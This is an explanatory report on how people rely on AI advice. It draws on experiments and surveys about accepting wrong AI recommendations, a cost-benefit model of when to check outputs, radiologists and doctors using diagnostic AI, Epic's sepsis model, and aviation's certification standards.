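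People also respond to whether an adviser's reasons match their own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers discussing everyday dilemmas. For example, a person who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser would recommend the time at home because being present matters. The second would also recommend time at home, but because turning down the promotion now would leave the person free for a bigger job later. The third would recommend the promotion because the money would support the family.

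Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite choice. They picked it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so the experiment did not measure acceptance of wrong advice. But it suggests that people will consider a recommendation they would not have favoured if the reasons sound right to them. Participants were more reluctant to hand over control. They rejected all three advisers 12% of the time for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf.

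### Would a human adviser have misled them too?

People also follow wrong advice from other people. An experiment that compares wrong AI advice with no advice can show that the advice did harm, but not that the harm came from the adviser being a machine. Skitka's flight experiment, the film questions and *AI Knows Best?* all have this limitation. To isolate the machine's role, the flight experiment would have needed a group of students with a human lookout who missed the same six events and gave the same six wrong instructions.

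In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, adults recruited online discussed questions with an adviser, either a chatbot or another participant, and saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser argued for the answer the person being advised already held, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65%. On the last question, when the adviser argued for a false answer, they agreed with the chatbot 63% of the time and with the human 33%.

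The chatbot and the human advisers differed in other ways, however. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers had no special knowledge of the questions. The researchers also assigned the human advisers' positions at random, so many had to defend an answer they did not believe. Those who argued for a false answer they had chosen themselves succeeded 43% of the time, which narrows the gap with the chatbot. Differences in skill do not seem to explain the whole gap, since Jones and colleagues cite research in which chatbots moved political opinions at least as effectively as expert debaters.

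Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot. Nearly all of those with the chatbot guessed that it was AI, but those with a human adviser guessed no better than chance. Participants with a human adviser were about equally likely to be persuaded whether they believed the adviser was an AI (51%) or a person (47%). This suggests that the chatbot's advantage came more from its arguments than from people's deference to machines, though participants' guesses are weaker evidence than randomly assigned labels would be.

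The photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues randomly labeled advice as coming from an algorithm or a human. Participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice under the algorithm label and 30% under the human label. The advice was nearly correct, but suppose people gave wrong advice the same weight. Someone who correctly guessed that a man weighs 160 pounds and then received advice of 200 would end up 18 pounds off under the algorithm label and 12 under the human label, so two thirds of the error would also have occurred with a human adviser.

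The right comparison depends on what the AI replaces. If it replaces a colleague's second opinion, the comparison is between how often people accept wrong advice from the AI and how often they would have accepted it from the colleague. An AI answer that appears unasked above search results may replace no adviser, and then the right comparison is with people who get no advice. In the film experiments, people without AI were far more willing to say that they did not know.

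## How can people distrust AI and still rely on it too much?

More people use AI than say they trust it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least one in five used it regularly without clearly trusting it. In advanced economies 58% used it regularly and 39% trusted it, compared with 80% and 57% in emerging ones.

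Newer surveys show a similar gap. Two come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults about AI in general. For *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults about chatbots and health. A third survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew about 30,900 responses from software developers and other technologists. The surveys measured trust differently, so the rows of the table are not directly comparable.

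| Survey | Use of AI | Trust and attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 47 countries, 2024–25 | 66% use it regularly | 46% are willing to trust it |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US adults, February 2026 | About half use chatbots, and a quarter do so daily | 40% expect AI to harm society, and about 60% lack confidence in AI companies |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, US adults, June 2026 | 34% use chatbots for health | 47% of these users find the information very or extremely helpful, and 48% somewhat helpful |
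| Stack Overflow, developers, 2026 | 80% use AI for at least an hour a day | 48% trust output when they can easily verify it, and 7% trust AI even for important decisions |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of its respondents have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that rise may come from new answer options. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks or only when they can easily verify the result. Some of them might have reported distrust without those options. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also warns that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear of the survey through Stack Overflow, so they may not represent all developers.

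Growing trust does not seem to explain why people use AI more. In 17 countries with earlier data, Gillespie and colleagues found that the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024, while the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Employees still used AI more over time. Among developers, use rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). ADTmag (2026) reports that many developers said in 2025 that they were becoming less confident in the results.

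Attitudes help predict who uses AI. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use among the general public, so trust accounts for about 23% of the variation in use. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Part of this link may exist because people who find a chatbot useful become more excited about AI.

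### What people distrust

Polls often combine distrust of the companies that make AI, worry about its effect on society, and doubt about its answers. Only doubt about an answer directly affects whether someone relies on it. A person may think a bank is greedy and still trust its cash machine to count the notes correctly.

Much of the distrust in the Pew surveys concerns companies, government and society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Neither figure measures how often people think a chatbot is wrong. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, but they are also more likely to expect it to harm society. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) likewise finds that excitement and nervousness about AI are nearly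 equal worldwide and often occur in the same people. Such worries can still slow AI through laws and elections, but they don't reliably predict whether someone will check an AI's answer.

People have more confidence in AI's answers than in its safety. In the global study, 65% of respondents believed AI systems could provide accurate and reliable output, while 52% believed they were safe and ethically sound. The study's main measure of trust combines willingness to rely on AI output with willingness to share information with AI, so someone who believes a chatbot's answers but refuses to give it personal data counts as less trusting.

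Doubts about accuracy keep some people away from chatbots. Among the half of US adults who don't use them, six in ten give lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. But six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least roughly one adult in ten reads AI answers without using a chatbot.

Those who use chatbots for health seem to have fewer doubts, since only 5% call the information unhelpful. But that figure leaves out people who stopped using chatbots because they found them useless, and information can seem helpful without being accurate. Among all adults, 28% say they use chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% say they use them because they are cheap or free. Users would lose both the speed and the low price if they checked each answer with a doctor.

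### When an answer is worth checking

A simple model shows how someone can doubt an AI system's answers and still accept them unchecked. Checking an output pays when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss if an error gets through, *d* is the chance that checking finds the error, and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

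Suppose an office uses an AI tool to prepare invoices. An error that gets through costs $500, a check finds 80% of errors, and each check takes $10 of an employee's time. The table compares a tool that is wrong 10% of the time with a later version that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose also that the employee knows both error rates and that correcting an error found by a check costs nothing extra. All the numbers are illustrative.

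| | Older tool (*p* = 10%) | Newer tool (*p* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss that a check prevents | $40 | $4 |
| Cost of a check | $10 | $10 |
| Does the employee check? | Yes | No |
| Share of outputs that pass with an error | 2% | 1% |
| Average cost per output, counting checks and errors | $20 | $5 |

The newer tool makes errors a tenth as often, but the employee stops checking, so the share of invoices that go out with an error only halves. If the office also gives the newer tool five times as much work, the number of wrong invoices sent out rises from 2 in 100 to 5 in 500. The employee is right to stop checking, because the average cost of an invoice falls from $20 to $5, though a customer who receives a wrong invoice may disagree.

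A smaller improvement could even increase the share of outputs with uncaught errors. Checking is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls below *c* ÷ (*L* × *d*), which is 2.5% here. People would therefore not check a tool that is wrong 2.4% of the time, and all of its errors would get through. That is more than the 2% that got past the checks on the older tool.

People can also distrust an AI system and still rely on it when it is quite unreliable. Someone may believe that 10% of the older tool's outputs are wrong but lack the knowledge to spot most errors, so that *d* is only 0.1. A check then prevents an average loss of $5 but costs $10, so this person skips it and lets all the errors through. They would also skip it if *d* were 0.8 but they bore only $100 of each $500 loss, because a check would save them only $8 on average, although it would save $40 in total.

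These doubters could do the work themselves, but that can cost more. If preparing an invoice by hand takes $60 of time and leaves an error in 2% of cases, the average cost is $70, compared with $50 for using the older tool without any checks. A person may therefore use a tool every day because they have no cheaper alternative, even though they expect one output in ten to be wrong. A pollster would record this person as distrusting AI, even though an experimenter would record them as relying on it too much.

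### How well the model fits

Developers' habits fit the model fairly well. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, and 61% use it for debugging. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that are already serving customers. Developers can check familiar code easily and well, whereas an error in a live system can do a lot of damage. When asked about trust, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, which was the most common answer. In the model's terms, these people's trust depends on *c* and *d*.

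Easy checks catch only some errors, however. ADTmag describes developers' complaints about AI code that looks plausible, compiles and still wastes their time. Compiling, which translates code into a form a computer can run, finds many mistakes with almost no effort, but it doesn't catch code that does the wrong thing. As AI systems improve, the remaining errors may be the hardest to find. In that case *d* falls along with *p*, and people have even less reason to check.

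Trust seems to affect how much employees check AI's work more than how often they use it. Gillespie and colleagues modelled which employees use AI most often and which engage with it critically, for example by verifying its output. Trust barely predicted how often employees used AI (a coefficient of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). It predicted critical engagement more strongly (−0.24), with more trusting employees tending to check less. Knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor of both use (0.46) and critical engagement (0.41), perhaps because it helps people check faster and find more errors. The data are employees' own reports from one point in time, so they cannot show what caused what.

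Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The study's measure of complacent use includes people who do such things only "rarely", so these figures don't mean that most employees routinely accept AI output without evaluating it.

Higher stakes should lead to more checking, and experiments on wrong advice give this some support. People did somewhat better when they were paid for accuracy in experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Shaw and Nave, though Shaw and Nave combined the bonus with feedback. Many people still followed bad advice, but the incentive was small, at 10 or 20 cents.

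Skitka's flight experiment is harder to reconcile with the model. The students trusted the monitor less than it deserved and had accurate instruments on the same screen, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Perhaps checking took more effort than it seems, because they were also steering with a joystick, and they lost little by making an error. But the attention research that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed suggests that people often stop checking from habit, without considering how much effort a check would take.

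### Whether reliance tracks accuracy

In the model, people respond to the error rate they perceive, which may differ from the true rate. The chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that reliance can only follow accuracy if people find out when the system is wrong. Outside an experiment, they often find out by checking.

Too much trust in a tool can last longer than too little, because people check a tool less when they trust it. Suppose the newer invoice tool is wrong 1% of the time, but an employee believes it is wrong 10% of the time. The employee checks every invoice, finds few errors and learns that the tool is better than expected. Another employee believes the older tool is wrong 1% of the time, when it is actually wrong 10% of the time. This employee never checks, so the belief can survive until a customer complains.

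People who refuse to use a tool also learn little about it. About seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Gottfried and colleagues they were unlikely to start within a year, and their view of chatbots' accuracy may rest on old systems or other people's stories. A population may therefore include many people who keep doubting AI too much because they don't use it, and many who keep trusting it too much because they use it without checking.

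Some errors are obvious without checking, as when a program crashes or a recipe fails. In such cases, people's reliance on AI should match its accuracy better than it does for medical or financial advice, where the result may take years to appear and may have several possible causes.

### Confidence displays and abstention

One way to reduce the cost of checking is to show people which outputs need it. Suppose the newer invoice tool marks 100 of every 1,000 invoices as uncertain, and 6 of its 10 errors are among them. A marked invoice then has a 6% chance of error, so checking it prevents an average loss of $24 and is worth the $10 cost. The employee checks only the 100 marked invoices and finds about 5 of the 6 errors, so about 5 errors get through instead of 10. If the tool had marked 100 invoices at random, they would contain about one error, and checking them would cost more than it saved.

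A confidence display is therefore useful only if confidence matches accuracy, and the bilingual experiments showed that language models also state some wrong answers confidently. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when people look up information.

An AI system can also abstain, meaning it gives no answer in some cases. If the invoice tool left the 100 uncertain invoices to the employee, only 4 of its errors would get through, plus any the employee made on those 100. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system. They gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones, and participants chose an option before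 seeing any advice.

One group received advice on all eight decisions. The researchers told the other group that the system would advise only when its input would be beneficial, then withheld advice on two decisions picked at random from the middle of the session. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right.

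The effect depended on how much people thought they knew. Among the roughly 30% who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% with the system that sometimes abstained and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-rated experts who always received advice also became less willing to accept it as the session went on, even though the advice was never bad. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort participants spent repeatedly comparing the advice with their own judgement, which abstention seemed to reduce.

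This suggests that abstention can reduce under-reliance among people who consider themselves experts. It does not show that abstention reduces over-reliance, because the system never gave wrong advice. Abstention did not improve the advice on the last two decisions, yet the self-rated experts accepted that advice more often. They might have accepted advice just as often from a system that withheld answers at random and was wrong on the rest.

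The comparison may also make abstention look better than it is. When one group received no advice, the other received a recommendation for one of two good options, even if the person had already chosen the other. Two such pointless suggestions could have annoyed people and made them less likely to accept later advice. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because switching between two good options doesn't improve a decision. An exploratory analysis found that abstention made self-rated experts more accurate, but the researchers would need a new experiment to confirm this.

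### When human review makes the result worse

In the model so far, checking can only remove errors. In practice, a reviewer may also "correct" an answer that was already right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

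Within these averages, when people were better than the AI system at a task, combining the two worked better than either alone, but when the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text.

One more term in the model can account for the first of these patterns. Let *f* be the chance that a check turns a right answer into a wrong one. Checking then reduces the number of errors only if

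*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the employee who checks invoices introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. With the older tool, checking 1,000 invoices removes 80 errors and adds 18. With the newer tool, it removes 8 errors and adds about 20. Equally careful checking therefore improves the older tool's output but makes the newer tool's output worse.

The experiments in that review tested systems that are now several years old, but the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues (2026) found the same loss. For every 100 cars, participants' overrides corrected about 10 of the AI system's wrong answers and changed about 21 of its right answers to wrong ones. If participants had kept rejecting right and wrong advice at the same rates, their overrides would have improved accuracy only if the system had been wrong on more than about 42% of the cars.

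As AI systems improve, they will do better alone on more tasks, so a reviewer whose *d* and *f* stay fixed is increasingly likely to do harm. Better ways of checking can change both numbers. A developer who tests AI code, or a mathematician who has a computer verify an AI proof, does not have to rely on whether the answer looks right.

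## Do doctors and hospitals hold AI back?

Hospitals were using software to help read scans long before chatbots existed, and researchers have tested how practising doctors respond to good and bad machine advice. Doctors gain little from advice that is better than their own judgement, and they often follow advice that is wrong.

### Good advice that did not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients. They did this with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI system had only the X-ray. For each possible condition, radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment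 or follow-up. The researchers measured the accuracy of these answers by how closely they agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI system alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, moving their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their estimates improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. They also took about 4% longer per patient with the predictions.

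Few of the radiologists seemed to distrust the system. In a closing survey, 16% thought it was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Paying some of them a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes in how radiologists updated their beliefs. The explanation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often it makes a given prediction for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers was:

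log(new odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

If the two sources were independent, the correct weights would both be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI then makes a prediction that is eight times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. The odds should rise from 0.25 to 2, a probability of 67%. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises only to about 34%.

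Giving the AI's prediction too little weight wastes information, but it should not make decisions worse than they would be without it. A radiologist who made only this mistake would still adjust their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

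For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The radiologist's 40% already takes the shadow into account. Among patients with such a shadow, a prediction of 30% might be twice as common in those without the condition as in those with it, in which case the radiologist should halve the odds, lowering the estimate to 25%. But a radiologist who compares the AI's 30% with the 10% average will treat it as further evidence of disease and, with the weights above, raise the estimate to about 50%.

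In the experiment, the AI's prediction pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of the assessments. Uncertain predictions did harm because radiologists tended to raise their estimates when they should have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give each case to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to both. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction. In a calculation for one common finding, if a missed diagnosis was treated as very harmful, the best policy involved a radiologist in about half of cases, usually without the AI's prediction.

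Applying that policy would be difficult, because the calculation treats one condition at a time and a single X-ray can show several. The AI's prediction might be near certain for the heart and uncertain for the lungs. With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists improved, although they had only a short introduction to the system. More training or experience might raise that share.

Doctors have also gained little from a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote the prompts for the model when it worked alone, so the doctors may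 have benefited less partly because their own prompts were worse.

An August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, uses such results to argue that doctors who supervise an AI system that outperforms them are likely to make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the four expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a large subset. They expect care to suffer because doctors tend to override algorithms and because doctors who come to depend on AI lose skill. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal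 Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

### Doctors who followed planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. The 44 doctors had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

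Doctors who received the planted errors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, and it was about 18 points for the diagnosis that doctors ranked first. Consulting the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information. The trial cannot rule that out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much of the 14-point gap came from the errors. Correct advice could have raised scores by 6 points, for example, and wrong advice lowered them by 8. The doctors' 20 hours of training did not prevent all mistakes. It may have prevented some, but the trial had no untrained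 doctors for comparison.

Radiologists also follow planted errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale for grading suspicion of cancer. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, they followed the changed advice in 65 of 180 cases, or 36.1%. When they saw it after a first reading, they wrongly revised their answer towards it in 33.9%. Some of the 36.1% may be mistakes they would have made anyway, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

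The similar rates suggest that asking doctors to record their own opinion first may give little protection. A heatmap showing which areas of the image had influenced the AI seemed to help more, as the rate fell from 36.1% to 17.8%. But every radiologist used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so they may also have become more familiar with the task or more suspicious of the advice. A study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) found less benefit from similar explanations. When the AI was wrong, reviewers given explanations specific to the image were correct 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for those given more general ones. The specific explanations led reviewers to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right.

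Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

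Doctors may also make the correct diagnosis despite an AI's error but still follow the AI when deciding what to do next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) asked trainee radiologists to classify breast images and choose the next step in each patient's care. When the AI's estimate was wrong, trainees often still chose the correct category, but in 19.4% of those cases they changed the patient's management to follow the AI, which the diagnoses alone would not have shown.

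How doctors respond to an AI error may depend on whether the tool raises a false alarm or misses something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study by Chen and colleagues in which ten readers assessed 60 mammograms with and without a commercial AI tool. When the tool missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed they also looked slightly less at those images. But when the tool marked a healthy patient as suspicious, readers were more likely to call the patient healthy (39% with the tool, 21% without). Missing alarms were also the harder problem to fix in Skitka's flight experiments.

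Errors in these experiments were far more common than they would be in a working system, so the results do not show how often AI misleads doctors in hospitals. Rarer errors would mislead doctors less often overall, though each one might be harder to catch.

### A lung-clot tool in daily use

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines what happened when a US hospital system introduced a tool that detects blood clots in the lungs. The tool puts an orange alert on scans in which it detects a clot, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. The data cover 117,063 scans signed by 389 radiologists, including 62,915 taken after the tool arrived at the relevant site. The table breaks down those 62,915 scans.

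| | Radiologist diagnoses a clot | Radiologist finds no clot |
|---|---|---|
| **AI detects a clot** | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| **AI detects no clot** | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists overrode about 16% of the AI's positive results and about 2% of its negative results, or 3% of the negatives when each radiologist counts equally, however many scans they read. Their high agreement with the negative results is weak evidence of trust in the tool, because a radiologist who never looked at its output would also find no clot in about nine scans out of ten.

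In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the scans the tool flagged. By the second year this had fallen to about 12%, and it stayed roughly stable after that. Initial aversion may therefore delay a useful tool by a year or two and then mostly fade. However, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether radiologists learned that the flags were usually right or stopped checking them as carefully. The tool's interface also improved over the period.

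After five years, the most sceptical radiologists still rejected about half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Years since medical school did not predict how often radiologists agreed with the tool. Those who agreed most often inspected about 26% of its alerts. Radiologists who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45% both rejected about 19% of its positive results, perhaps because the first group ignored the tool and the second found reasons to doubt it.

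The study has no independent diagnosis for each scan, so it is hard to say how often the overrides were right. The best evidence comes from patients who had another scan within 30 days.

| First scan | Second scan: both find no clot | Second scan: both find a clot | Second scan: only the radiologist finds a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist rejected the AI's positive result | 65.4% | 30.8% | About 4% |
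| Radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect | 54.2% | 14.6% | 31.2% |

At face value, radiologists were right about two thirds of the time when they rejected a positive result. But only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days and, judging from the study's figures, each row covers no more than about 60 patients. Doctors are also more likely to rescan patients they are still worried about. And a second scan can differ from the first because a new clot has formed or treatment has cleared an old one. The 54.2% in the second row therefore does not show that the radiologists' original diagnoses were wrong.

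Distrust could have held this tool back only slightly. If radiologists had accepted every result, only 3.3% of diagnoses would have changed, and some of those changes would have been for the worse. The share of scans with a diagnosed clot barely changed after the tool arrived, from 10.11% to 10.25%. The average time from order to diagnosis also changed little, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours. For the typical radiologist, nearly all alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the tool could do little to help them see urgent scans sooner.

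Scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, with no clear change in patient deaths. This could mean the tool made radiologists more productive, but the hospitals' staffing and total number of scans changed too.

### What doctors use AI for

Doctors have adopted other kinds of AI quickly. In surveys by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, the share of doctors using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 81% in 2026. They used it mostly for summaries and documentation, and only 17% of doctors used it to help with diagnosis.

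Some outputs are easier to check than others, which could explain much of this pattern. A doctor who has just seen a patient can correct a draft note from memory, whereas checking a diagnosis may require another test. Regulation may also contribute. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, exempts administrative software from the rules for medical devices. It also exempts some software that advises doctors, if they can review the basis for its advice themselves. This second exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, which generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

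General-purpose chatbots are even easier for doctors to access. A doctor can ask one a question on a phone without the hospital buying anything or the FDA reviewing that use. The hospital may ban this, but it cannot easily detect it.

### What clearance, payment and liability hold back

Before selling most medical AI products, a manufacturer must get FDA clearance by showing that the product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. This takes time and money, but it has not kept many products out of radiology. According to Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the FDA has cleared more than 1,100 radiology AI devices, and the main obstacle is now putting them to use.

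The AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) report that roughly 60% of medical AI pilots never lead to sustained use. The problems they describe include systems that perform worse in settings they were not designed for and systems that disrupt existing work. These are flaws in the tools, so the 60% figure does not measure excessive distrust.

Approval has a larger effect on what AI may do without a doctor. Most cleared tools support a doctor's decision. One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the image. The AMA and the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, say AI should assist doctors and not replace their judgement. These positions may reflect concern for patients, but both organisations also represent people whose work AI could replace.

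Insurers' payment rules reinforce the doctor's role. US insurers usually pay for a doctor's interpretation of a scan, and they do not always pay extra when the doctor uses software. If a radiologist must still read every scan, a hospital that buys an AI tool pays for both, and it saves money only if the tool speeds up the radiologist or prevents other costs. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists worked slightly slower with AI. The savings came from leaving some cases to AI alone, which current practice mostly rules out.

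Uncertainty about who would be liable for an AI system's mistakes gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. Medical Economics reports that liability, regulation and payment also limit tests of AI working alone with real patients. The rules are therefore hard to revise, because regulators and insurers want evidence from real care, and the rules make that evidence difficult to collect.

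These checks can also speed the adoption of a technology that does not merit it. Pesapane points to computer-aided detection, earlier software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it, US insurers paid for it, and hospitals adopted it widely. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. More doubt at the start might have saved money without making patients worse off.

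### When doctors were right to be suspicious

Epic, a US company that makes electronic health records, developed a model to warn hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals began using it without FDA clearance and with little independent evidence of how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

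Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of these cases. It would have triggered alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 12% involved sepsis. Many of those alerts would have been redundant because doctors had already started treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

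Epic's model scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. Nurses who responded slowly to the model's alerts would have seemed to rely on AI too little, even though most of the alerts were false.

Ignoring every alert would still have been a mistake, since some patients did need treatment and a quick check is a small burden compared with a missed case of sepsis. But trusting the model more would not have helped doctors find the 1,709 patients for whom it gave no warning. In 2022 Epic revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

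## What has aviation learned about trusting automation?

Hospitals could install Epic's sepsis model without a regulator's approval, but airlines need approval for any system that helps fly an aircraft. Aviation therefore has decades of experience with approving systems before they are used. It also has a detailed record of how crews use approved systems, because investigators study what the crew and the machines did before each major accident.

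### What certification demands

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of airliner and its onboard systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives allowable failure rates for these systems based on how severe the consequences of a failure would be.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
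| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or discomfort for them | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to be reliable, or a few serious injuries or deaths | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the last figure to an overall goal of less than one accident caused by system failures per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that rate.

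No manufacturer can prove by test flying that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to fly that many.

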